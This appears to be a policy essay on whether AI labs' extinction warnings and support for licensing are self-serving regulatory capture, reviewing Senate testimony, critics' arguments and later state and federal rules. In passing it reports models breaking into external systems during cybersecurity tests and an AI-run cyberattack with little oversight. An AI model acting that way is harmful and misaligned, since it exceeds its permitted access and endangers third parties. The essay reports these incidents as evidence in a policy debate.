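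Marcus, who supported licensing, raised the best-known objection to it at the same hearing where it was proposed. He added the objection to Altman's list of dangers and said he fully agreed with the rest. In his opening statement, he said that the companies' preferred plan amounted to "trust us" and that OpenAI had become largely beholden to Microsoft. Yet he also told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to someone sitting next to him. A person's manner is poor evidence of sincerity, but the remark shows that Marcus could believe Altman about the danger without trusting OpenAI to manage it.

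Several senators had similar worries. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. Blumenthal warned that rules could help "the big guys to get bigger" and that companies would outmaneuver any agency without enough scientific expertise. At least some legislators were therefore aware of the risk of regulatory capture when they considered Altman's licensing proposal. Congress did not create the agency he asked for.

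### Who endorsed licensing at the later hearings

On 25 July 2023 Amodei testified before the same subcommittee with two academics. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal had helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Before any of them spoke, Blumenthal listed the rules on which he thought the two parties were beginning to agree. The first was a licensing regime for companies engaged in high-risk AI development, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) record for that day.

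Amodei focused on biological weapons. Some steps in making them require knowledge that people cannot find in textbooks or through a search engine, and Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could supply it. He asked for auditing and a requirement that new models pass safety tests before release. This requirement would work as a licence if a government body decided which models had passed, though he did not present it as one.

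The witnesses on 12 September were Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Blumenthal and Hawley had just published a legislative framework that proposed a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Smith (2023) welcomed the framework, and Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) highlighted his description of it as "a strong and positive step". Dally argued that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", because anyone could read the algorithms and send the software anywhere. Hartzog urged Congress to go beyond half measures such as transparency and ethical principles.

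The companies that most clearly supported licensing were OpenAI, which had the leading model, and Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. IBM was lukewarm, and Dally, whose company sold chips to almost every developer, stressed how hard AI would be to contain. Economic theory would predict that companies would divide this way over a barrier to entry. But Marcus and Graham also supported licensing, and neither had a frontier model to protect. Commercial interest may therefore explain why particular companies were for or against licences, but not all of the support for them.

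### Shared panels and the extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after Altman's testimony, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. So did Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, who had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers.

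The statement was short so that people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it. It did not propose a licence, an agency, a pause or any other policy. That made it useful evidence that people both inside and outside the companies were concerned about extinction. But the list of names did not show which signatories wanted strict rules for the labs and which ran the labs.

An open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March had divided the same people more clearly. It called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Bengio, Russell and Marcus signed it, while Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not. Marcus told the Senate that he agreed with the spirit of the letter but not its exact terms. Altman told Hawley that the letter's framing was wrong and that audits and safety standards mattered, not a fixed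 length of time. The division between outsiders and industry was not complete, since Elon Musk signed the letter while setting up his own AI company.

Altman also told Hawley that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. If so, the pause would have done the company little harm in the short run, and his opposition to it isn't strong evidence of greed. A longer pause would have hurt OpenAI more, because competitors could have caught up with GPT-4 before OpenAI could train a successor.

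The hearings also blurred the distinction because the subcommittee seated executives and academics together and asked them much the same questions. Blumenthal introduced Amodei, Bengio and Russell as "three true experts" who had given objective views of the danger. Amodei was an expert, but he also ran a company, and the introduction gave him the same standing as two professors. Advocacy groups also made no distinction between executives and academics. In *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'*, Aguirre (2023) of the Future of Life Institute applauded the committee for consulting "thoughtful, leading experts". The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) commended the witnesses as a group for discussing existential risk.

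This was reasonable for the groups at the time, since an executive who confirmed their fears before Congress made those fears harder to dismiss. It later became a liability. Someone who suspected Amodei of exaggerating the danger for profit had seen independent scientists give much the same warning beside him, and might conclude that they were all part of one campaign. This doubt about the scientists' independence could arise even if nobody had deceived anyone.

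Senator Hawley said at the July hearing that he was confident AI would be good for the companies but less confident that it would be good for the American people. His nightmare was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled the technology. He could therefore take the warnings seriously and still want rules that the companies had not asked for.

### Leach's study of the hearings

Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is the most systematic account of this testimony. It covers all six of the subcommittee's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach classified each witness by affiliation, then marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes. She was looking for shared assumptions about AI that might serve the industry, on the theory that power often works by shaping what people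 think is in their interest.

She found three such assumptions, which industry witnesses often voiced and senators often accepted: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values. In her view, these beliefs made present harms seem worth accepting and strong regulation seem futile or unpatriotic. She similarly read Altman's concern for small firms as an appeal to the American dream, from a company whose industry buys up small firms or hires away their founders.

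Leach writes that witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but how far this is true depends on how one counts. She lists 21 witnesses and places eight (38%) in the technology industry alone. Adding Marcus, Bengio and the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell, whom she places partly in industry, makes 11 (52%). Adding two more whom she classifies as formerly in industry makes 13 (62%). Her text gives the share as ten of sixteen, which does not match the list. Only Altman and Amodei ran frontier labs. Three of the other executives ran young companies that made or detected synthetic voices and images, and they had no obvious reason to want what OpenAI wanted.

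Anybody watching the hearings faced the same difficulty she had with Marcus and Bengio. Both have had ties to companies, and both have criticized the industry. Whether the result is a minority or a majority depends on whether they are counted as industry or as independent.

The study is better evidence of what people said than of who persuaded whom. Leach quotes Durbin's remarks on the enormous potential of AI as an example of senators accepting the industry's view, but he made them in his opening statement, before any witness had spoken. She also matches Dally's remark about the genie with a similar one from Booker, but Booker made his in May and Dally in September. The senators might have picked up these ideas from earlier private meetings, newspapers or using ChatGPT. Leach coded the themes alone and did not report how often witnesses or senators challenged them.

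She is also a committed critic of AI. She calls the term marketing and holds that models merely copy patterns from their training material, which does not describe what AI systems could do by 2026. This affects her conclusions, because someone who thinks claims about powerful AI are hype will naturally treat warnings about it as marketing too. Her claim that Altman and Blumenthal were unwilling to consider limiting the companies' power is too strong, since both supported licences, and Altman agreed that an agency should be able to revoke them.

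Her findings are still relevant to the accusation, but they may surprise its supporters, because the themes she identifies are mostly arguments for light regulation. If the industry did shape the senators' thinking as she believes, the result would be corrosive capture rather than an entry barrier.

### How people read the testimony in 2023

Altman's appearance at the hearing surprised most early commentators. GeekWire (2023) called it a "marked contrast" with earlier tech leaders and noted that he wanted oversight to fall mainly on the few companies able to train the largest models. Blumenthal had heard plenty of industries say they were "all in favor of rules, but not those rules". At the end of the hearing, though, he said he sensed a "genuine and authentic" willingness to take part.

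O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that Altman and other industry leaders welcomed oversight but warned against rules they considered too heavy-handed. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, thought Altman's proposals did not go far enough and should have included limits on the use of AI in policing. She found it "such an irony" that people rushing AI systems into commercial use were voicing concern about their harms.

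West objected that Altman had asked for too little. The objection that he had asked for too much, and for his own benefit, became prominent over the following months through essays by open-source advocates and investors. Both sets of critics treated his concern as suspect, but a legislator who agreed with West would add to Altman's list of rules, while one who agreed with the investors would reject it.

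### Altman's testimony in 2025

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate again, before the Commerce Committee under Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who opposed European-style rules for AI. The other witnesses were Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Tech Policy Press reported that the executives urged a hands-off approach, which it called a "notable shift in posture" for some of them, including Altman. He asked for rules that do "not slow us down". He also said that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead, although he had proposed such approval two years earlier.

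Many people took the reversal as proof that Altman had never meant what he said in 2023. Some evidence supports this. He had asked for a licence that would apply mainly to future systems, left the details to others and opposed a pause, and OpenAI lobbied that same year to soften the European Union's AI Act. But he had voiced his concern before he had an AI company to protect. In early 2015, several months before OpenAI was founded, he wrote the sentence that Blumenthal read out in 2023, calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In another post at about that time, he argued that governments should regulate the technology. He may have been sincere about the danger and about regulation in general, but less attached to licensing than he appeared.

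The reversal also counts against the view that he wanted licences to keep out competitors. OpenAI had more serious competitors in 2025 than in 2023, including developers of open-weight models in China, so if licensing had been a plan to exclude them, he had more reason to pursue it than before. He may still have wanted an entry barrier but seen no chance of getting one, or American licences might not have stopped Chinese developers. But opposing government approval fits better with trying to avoid regulation than with trying mainly to subject rivals to it.

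A simpler explanation is the change of government. In 2023 Altman spoke to a Democratic chairman who was open to a new agency, and Graham, a Republican, welcomed the idea of licences. By May 2025 President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order, and Altman was speaking to a Republican chairman at a hearing about competition with China. Smith, who had welcomed Blumenthal and Hawley's framework in September 2023, also joined the call for restraint. The shift by both executives suggests a common cause, though they also had shared interests because Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

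This explanation is not very flattering. If an executive changes his position on licensing to match that of the senators he is addressing, they can learn little from his testimony about what he believes. The Senate learned only in 2025 what Altman would say to a committee less sympathetic to licensing.

OpenAI's interests had changed as well. Altman told the Commerce Committee that "investment in infrastructure is critical", according to The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*, and all four executives asked for simpler policy on AI projects and fundraising. A company loses more from a delayed release if it is spending heavily on data centres. The systems Altman had wanted licensed were also two years closer, so a licensing rule might now have applied to OpenAI's next product. When he mentioned the worry about China to Welch in 2023, it was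 a reason for caution in designing an agency, but he now treated it as a reason not to require approval at all.

Political and commercial conditions changed in the same period, and both changes made licensing less attractive to OpenAI, so their effects are hard to separate. Internal documents from 2023 might show how seriously the company took its own proposal. The two hearings alone support the limited conclusion that Altman's backing for licences depended on circumstances. They are much weaker evidence that he had invented the danger, because someone can still fear a technology after deciding that a particular rule would be too costly or has no chance of passing.

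They are even weaker evidence about the people who had testified beside him. The 2025 panel had no academic to say whether approval before release was still a good idea. Marcus had argued for it in 2023 because he thought somebody should check a product before a hundred million people use it, and that argument does not depend on whether OpenAI agrees.

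## The critics' arguments and the replies to them

Within two months of Altman's testimony in May 2023, an investor, two computer scientists and an open-source programmer had published arguments against licensing AI. All expected licences to favour the leading companies, but they disagreed about whether those companies were honest and whether the danger was real.

### The investors' case

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, made all four claims, about motive, effect, service and truth. He borrowed Yandle's terms "Baptists" and "bootleggers" for people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity and for chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". He expected the bootleggers to win and to use the Baptists as cover. As an example, he cited the Dodd-Frank Act and wrote that the banks that were "too big to fail" in 2008 had since become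 much larger. This is consistent with capture, but it does not show that the Act caused the banks' growth.

Andreessen conceded that attacking people's motives was not enough, so he also argued that the danger was not real. He wrote that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it will no more develop goals than a toaster will. He also complained that believers in the danger offered no testable hypothesis and could not say how anyone would recognise a danger zone.

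Andreessen's complaint about testing was fair in 2023. His comparison with a toaster is weaker, because a program does not have to be alive to do something its developers did not intend. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models broke into external systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents are the kind of observation that Andreessen said was missing, though they do not show that AI could kill everyone.

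Andreessen then returned to motives, writing that AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers" and that some of the scientists who build AI exaggerate its danger to claim credit for its importance. He gave a group at Stanford as one example of people paid to attack AI. Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, pointed out that the group had reported many benefits of AI as well as causes for concern. Pay is also a poor test of honesty, since it would count against Andreessen too, whose firm makes money when AI companies succeed.

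Andreessen accepted that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He proposed enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence, with "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever".

Martin Casado, a partner at the same firm, made a narrower case to a Senate forum on 6 December 2023, without accusing the labs of inventing the danger. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, complained that people who predicted the end of humanity offered little or no data, and he expected "incumbent behemoths" to exploit licensing in ways that hurt start-ups. He asked the senators to protect open-source AI and spent much of his statement warning against a ban, although Biden's order had only required reports.

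Casado also argued that open code is safer because thousands of people can search it for flaws. This is a good argument for ordinary software, which programmers can read, but publishing a model's weights does not reveal what the model will do. Casado wrongly told the senators that recent advances had solved this problem. Researchers could explain only fragments of how a large model reached its answers. Outsiders can still learn a good deal by experimenting on open weights, which supports a more modest version of his argument.

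Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) later extended the accusation to advocacy groups, claiming that their financial backers often have an interest in slowing competitors down. Proof that a particular group took money from such backers would support the claim that risk warnings serve leading AI companies, but only for that group's warnings.

### Howard's objection to "Frontier AI Regulation"

Open-source advocates more specifically criticized the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which listed licensing among its options. Seven of its 24 authors gave an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, noted these connections but did not allege bad faith. Two of the paper's authors had given him early drafts, and a third helped him strengthen his criticism. He also saw no contradiction in executives warning about AI while building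 it, because they had explained that they needed the best models to study the risks.

Howard argues that requiring AI models to be safe would concentrate power in the companies that build them. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on safe models must therefore deny the public direct access to them and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. The company's staff can still adapt the full model freely and use it to build a better one, so their advantage over everyone else grows. People who are shut out then have a strong incentive to steal the weights or seek positions where they control them.

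He argued that if progress in AI stalls, licensing will be unnecessary and may cause some regulatory capture, but "we can live with it". If AI instead becomes the most powerful technology in history, he warned, concentrated control of it could destroy society. His argument is therefore strongest if the labs are right about how powerful AI will become, which sets him apart from Andreessen. It relies only on the effect claim.

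Howard thought there was time to wait, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. That advice looks much weaker now. According to Axios, an unreleased OpenAI model had produced advances on ten major open problems in mathematics by August 2026.

Howard proposed regulating how people use models but not how developers build them. Anyone who did harm with AI would be liable for it, and anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this and, in some cases, pass an audit first. He reasoned that a model cannot cause harm until somebody uses it. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed are a problem for this reasoning, because they happened while the developers were testing their own models. Howard could answer that a test is also a use, but then his rules would have to apply inside the lab and would begin to resemble the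 ones he opposed.

Liability is also limited because it deters only people who can be found and can pay, and it takes effect after the damage is done. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate development only where a model could do so much harm that later remedies would be insufficient.

They had also anticipated much of the effect claim. They thought licensing would be excessive for the AI systems of 2023 and might be justified only for the highest-risk activities. They suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply, and warned that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies. To guard against regulatory capture, they proposed using independent expertise, rotating regulators between roles and requiring a waiting period before former regulators could work for companies they had overseen.

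These measures help a small company that wants to run a closed model, but not a developer of any size that wants to release the weights of a very capable one. As Howard pointed out, an open model trained exactly like an approved closed one could still fail to give the same guarantees, because anybody could retrain it for another purpose. A subsidy cannot fix that, and a licence that requires lasting control over a model rules out open release. Liability for strangers' misuse can also rule it out.

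### Whether exemptions for small developers last

Defenders of licensing usually answer the claim that it would shut out competitors by pointing to thresholds that exempt small firms. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (June 2023), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubted that such an exemption would last. They noted that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. If language models followed the same course, a capability that cost $100 million would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, could be trained for less than $1 million, using 384 chips for 60 days. They argued that licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time" before more people could afford such a model than anyone could police.

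As chips get cheaper, more small companies cross a fixed compute threshold, which is partly why Ball objected to such thresholds. Better algorithms let developers produce a dangerous model with less computation, so a fixed threshold misses more dangerous models. Anderljung and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested a threshold that falls over time, which would keep dangerous models within the rule but also bring in smaller developers. Raising the threshold would exempt those developers but let more dangerous models through. Legislators can keep adjusting the threshold, but they cannot promise small developers a permanent exemption without weakening the rule.

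A delay of a few years may still be valuable if people use it to repair vulnerable software or prepare for pandemics. Whether that justifies the harm to competition depends on how dangerous the models are, which Kapoor and Narayanan did not try to settle.

The critics also claimed that licensing could not be enforced and that it would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. Despite the apparent conflict, these claims can both be true if universities and start-ups obey the law while criminals and foreign governments ignore it. The worry about foreign developers gained some support in 2026, when Kimi K3, a Chinese model with open weights, reached the level of the best American models, according to Axios. An American licence could not have stopped its release. But licensing could still be useful if it reduced the number of people who build such models in the United States.

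Kapoor and Narayanan called the lobbying for licences regulatory capture, although lobbying that has not yet changed policy is at most attempted capture. As a remedy, they proposed that a more diverse group of academics, companies and non-profits develop and evaluate advanced models. They accepted that open models would need guardrails but did not yet say which ones.

People can doubt licensing without suspecting its supporters' motives. Daniel Carpenter, whose work with Moss set the standard of proof for regulatory capture, has studied whether governments could license AI the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. *An FDA for AI?*, which he wrote with Ezell, gives several reasons to think that a simple version of this approach would suit frontier AI badly.

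### The scientists' quarrel in autumn 2023

In a late October 2023 interview with *The Australian Financial Review*, Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded the Google Brain research group, accused big technology companies of "lying" about some AI risks to shut down competition, according to VentureBeat. He seemed to have Altman in mind, among others. Ng had taught Altman at Stanford, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023).

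Ng was more careful in writing. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published that week in his newsletter, The Batch, he did not doubt that many people who feared extinction were sincere, and he directed the accusation at lobbyists for large companies. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, he told a Senate forum that companies were hyping fear to create rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He added that non-profits had a financial incentive to invent phantoms and then raise money to fight them. This accusation concerns the non-profits' own motives and does not show that they serve the labs.

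Geoffrey Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger, which does not fit the idea of a plot by big technology companies. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He told Hinton that he was "inadvertently helping" the companies that wanted to restrict open AI, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). This is the mildest form of the claim that risk warnings serve leading AI companies, because LeCun accepted that Hinton was honest, and Hinton could have been helping those companies even if he was right about the danger.

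LeCun named Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as the people "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", according to Futurism. But VentureBeat reported that he also told readers he had never used the word "lying" and thought some of these leaders were "genuinely worried about existential risk". He attributed their behaviour to a superiority complex that led them to think they could be trusted with AI but the public could not.

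LeCun was less generous later. After Anthropic described a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, he accused such companies of using questionable studies to frighten people into rules against open models, according to The Decoder. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that by October 2026 he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and considered Amodei "deluded". Calling Amodei deluded disputes the truth of his warnings but implies that he believes them.

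A survey gives broader evidence than Hinton's departure from Google. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A few companies are unlikely to have invented a fear so widespread among people they do not employ. However, researchers can share a mistake, and Ng had already objected to judging the risk by averaging people's opinions.

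Ng preferred to break the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. For human extinction within a century he gave:

- less than 1 in 1,000 that a leading AI system would adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity;
- less than 1 in 100 that other AI systems would fail to raise the alarm or stop it;
- less than 1 in 100 that it would gain the means to kill everyone.

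The product is 1 in 10 million. Ng offered the calculation as an illustration and called some of its assumptions debatable. The probabilities for the second and third steps are the most doubtful, because each should assume that the earlier steps have happened. An AI system capable of manipulating people into using nuclear weapons would probably also be good at avoiding detection. If those two steps each had a probability of one half once the first had occurred, the result would be 1 in 4,000. The calculation also covers only one route to extinction. The method is sensible, but the answer depends almost entirely on the numbers used.

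Ng also objected to compute thresholds, which he compared to regulating motors by horsepower. He argued that governments should regulate devices and cars instead, since a small motor can power a dangerous medical device and a large one can drive a harmless car. The comparison understates how much size matters in an AI model, because more computation tends to give a model a wider range of abilities. For that reason, Anderljung and colleagues thought compute was a useful first filter.

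Ng proposed regulating applications instead, with stricter duties for those that reach more people. An AI service with 100 million users would have to disclose more than one with 100 users. He reasoned partly that organisations with many users can afford to comply. Anderljung and colleagues had said much the same about developers who can afford a great deal of computation. Both sides therefore accepted that a threshold could spare small companies, but they disagreed about what it should measure. Ng's threshold would suit open-weight developers better, because a company can release a powerful model without serving many users itself. It would also miss a dangerous model that few people had yet used.

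### From a motive to a falsehood

If every executive who signed the 2023 extinction statement did so for profit, their signatures would be weak evidence that AI is dangerous, but that would not be a reason to think it is safe. Hinton's warning and any test result that outsiders could check would be unaffected.

Having an interest in a claim also doesn't make the claim false. Labs may gain if people believe that AI is dangerous, and investors in open models may gain if people believe that it is not. If interest made a claim false, both beliefs would be false, which is impossible because one denies the other.

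Ng himself came close to this view a year after the quarrel. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch, he listed several rewards for spreading fear, including publicity and investors' interest. He also described how people who are praised for a mild warning may make stronger ones, partly to stay consistent with what they said. But he then wrote that motives are hard to guess, and that he preferred to argue about what a policy would do.

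### Vance and Sacks

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Vance proposed avoiding excessive regulation, which would spare start-ups the cost of compliance but would also give the leading labs the weaker regulation that companies seek through corrosive capture.

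Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state laws (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing". Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but it does not refute the effect claim, because an industry can thrive while its smaller firms disappear.

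The administration's conduct raises more doubt about the truth claim. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the administration had twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models because it feared cyberattacks, and that officials privately admitted a wholly hands-off approach was untenable. They had resisted regulation for more than a year and gained nothing obvious by reversing themselves. Their change of mind is therefore better evidence of danger than another warning from a lab, although they probably relied on the labs for some of their information.

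### Extinction as a distraction from present harms

Some critics of the industry want more regulation and accuse the labs of using talk of extinction to avoid it. Kayser-Bril (2026), who writes for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decisions, compares AI companies with tobacco companies in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Cigarette makers answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI companies, in his account, draw attention to a hypothetical catastrophe so that discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information seem minor. He makes both the motive claim and the truth claim, but the effect he describes is corrosive capture. He implies that legislators should return to documented harms.

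His main evidence is a change in official language. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. He writes that some months later she pushed to water down much of the European Union's AI Act.

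The sequence is suggestive, but it does not show that the first event caused the last. Some details also fit the argument poorly. Kayser-Bril attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, although a non-profit published it and many independent scientists signed it. He treats the call for a pause in March 2023 as part of the industry's strategy because Elon Musk signed it, but Altman and Amodei did not sign it. Alarm about the future also did not stop legislators from adding duties for the companies. That summer, the European Parliament's version of the AI Act included what Howard called "sweeping new regulation of foundation model development".

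Attention is limited, and a senator who spends an afternoon on extinction cannot spend it on deepfakes. Ng, who opposes most of the rules that AlgorithmWatch would favour, made the same complaint. Warnings about extinction can draw attention away from present harms even if nobody intends it. Anderljung and colleagues tried to avoid this by also calling for urgent action on present risks, but they could not control how legislators would divide their time.

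### Concentration without bad faith

By 2026 one version of the argument had almost entirely dropped the accusation of bad faith. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, accepts that AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he regards many leaders of the frontier labs as thoughtful people. But he objects in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that "good intentions are not a governance system". His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski thought the company's real mistake was assuming it had the right to make the decision.

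He fears a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do advanced work only if a few companies let them. He proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, that would give academics enough computing power to work at the frontier without joining a lab. Governments could keep their safety rules, since the commons could apply for a licence like anyone else.

Konwinski's evidence also complicates the claim that the warnings have the effect of shutting out competitors. He writes that training a new frontier model now costs billions of dollars in total, and that universities are essentially unable to use the best systems that grew out of their own research. That concentration arose without a federal licensing law, so rejecting licences would not end it, although introducing them might make it worse.

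### The critics' interests and what remains of their case

Most of the critics have interests of their own:

| Critic | Claims | Remedy | Interest or affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | All four | Existing law, defensive AI, no barriers to open source | Invests in AI start-ups |
| Casado | Effect; doubts the danger | Protect open source | Partner in the same firm |
| Howard | Effect | Regulate use and require disclosure | Open-source developer |
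| Kapoor and Narayanan | Effect | More diverse developers | University researchers |
| Ng | Motive, effect, truth | Regulate applications by reach | Runs a fund that backs AI companies |
| LeCun | Effect, truth, a mild form of service; motive at times | Keep AI open | Meta until he founded AMI Labs |
| Vance and Sacks | Motive, effect | Less regulation | Elected office; venture capital |
| Kayser-Bril | Motive, truth, corrosive capture | Return to present harms | Works for an advocacy group |
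| Konwinski | Effect | A funded research commons | Is organising such a commons |

These interests don't prove the critics wrong, any more than the labs' interests prove the labs wrong. But they make the number of critics a poor guide to whether the critics are right, since a dozen investors may oppose licences for the same reason. Joe Lonsdale is a partial exception. He has invested in Anthropic and would presumably profit if rules protected it, yet he warned in September 2026 that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favoured risked creating an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). His venture firm also backs other technology companies, so it is unclear whether he would gain or lose overall from such rules.

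The labs' interests also differ from one another. Axios noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (22 July 2026) that companies with closed models stood to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Two days later, the head of Nvidia published a defence of open models and rallied OpenAI and others to sign a letter supporting them.

The claim that the labs invented the danger is wrong, because scientists with no stake in the labs share the fear and some of the executives voiced it before they had companies to protect. The claim that the warnings are meant to shut out competitors is unproven. LeCun and Ng, the scientists who pressed it hardest, both acknowledged that some people who voiced such fears were sincere. As for whether the warnings have helped the labs, Hinton may have made licences more popular, but Congress did not pass the licensing law that would have benefited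 the labs.

The claim that regulation shuts out competitors is defensible, but in a narrower form than Andreessen gave it. A well-designed threshold can exempt a small start-up, at least for some years, but a rule that demands lasting control of highly capable models would still stop developers from releasing the weights of those models. Amodei considers such control necessary because nobody can recall a dangerous model once others have copies, while Howard considers it dangerous because it leaves the most powerful technology in a few hands. Both can be right, and a legislator who thinks so has to decide which danger is greater, regardless of either man's motives.

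## Which developers the rules would cover and what compliance costs

In 2023, critics of licensing could only argue about what future rules might do to small companies. Legislators have since written enough rules to check those arguments. None of the six best-known would require developers to get the kind of licence Altman described to the Senate. All six use a compute threshold to decide which developers have the main duties, and four also use a financial test.

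| Rule | Status | Who has the main duties | Licence, disclosure or audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and of others that the European Commission designates | Disclosure to regulators, with compulsory testing |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Disclosure to the government |
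| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP that cost over $100 million to train | Audit, with safety duties before training and release |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Same two tests as SB 53 | Disclosure and registration |
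| US FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and more again above $5 billion and $10 billion | Disclosure for all, registration and a yearly audit for the second tier, a licensed verifier for the third |

### Duties that grow with the developer

SB 53 requires very little of smaller companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis of the bill, describes two tiers. A developer that has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP but has revenue of $500 million or less must publish facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, give people a way to contact the company, and report critical safety incidents. Only a developer with more revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and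 the law sets no standard for how strict that framework must be. An earlier version set the revenue threshold at $100 million and required independent audits from 2030, but legislators raised the threshold and dropped the audits to meet opponents' objections.

New York's law requires a form of registration, as Guha and colleagues define it, though it comes closer to a licence. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This counts as registration because the statement covers details such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts. The clause on civil penalties for missing documents and unreported incidents names only large developers.

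The New York State Senate's original text of the RAISE Act defined a large developer as a company that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the final version replaced this with California's revenue test. A start-up with no revenue is therefore not a large developer under the final version, even if it has spent more than $100 million on training.

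The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts AI developers into tiers by what they spend as well as what they earn, and its lowest tier has no minimum revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, welcomes this as the end of a loophole for rich laboratories without revenue, and estimates that the top tier would cover roughly five companies. But part of the loophole remains, because the second tier requires both a set level of spending and more than $50 million in revenue. A company that had spent $2 billion and earned nothing would have only the lightest duties.

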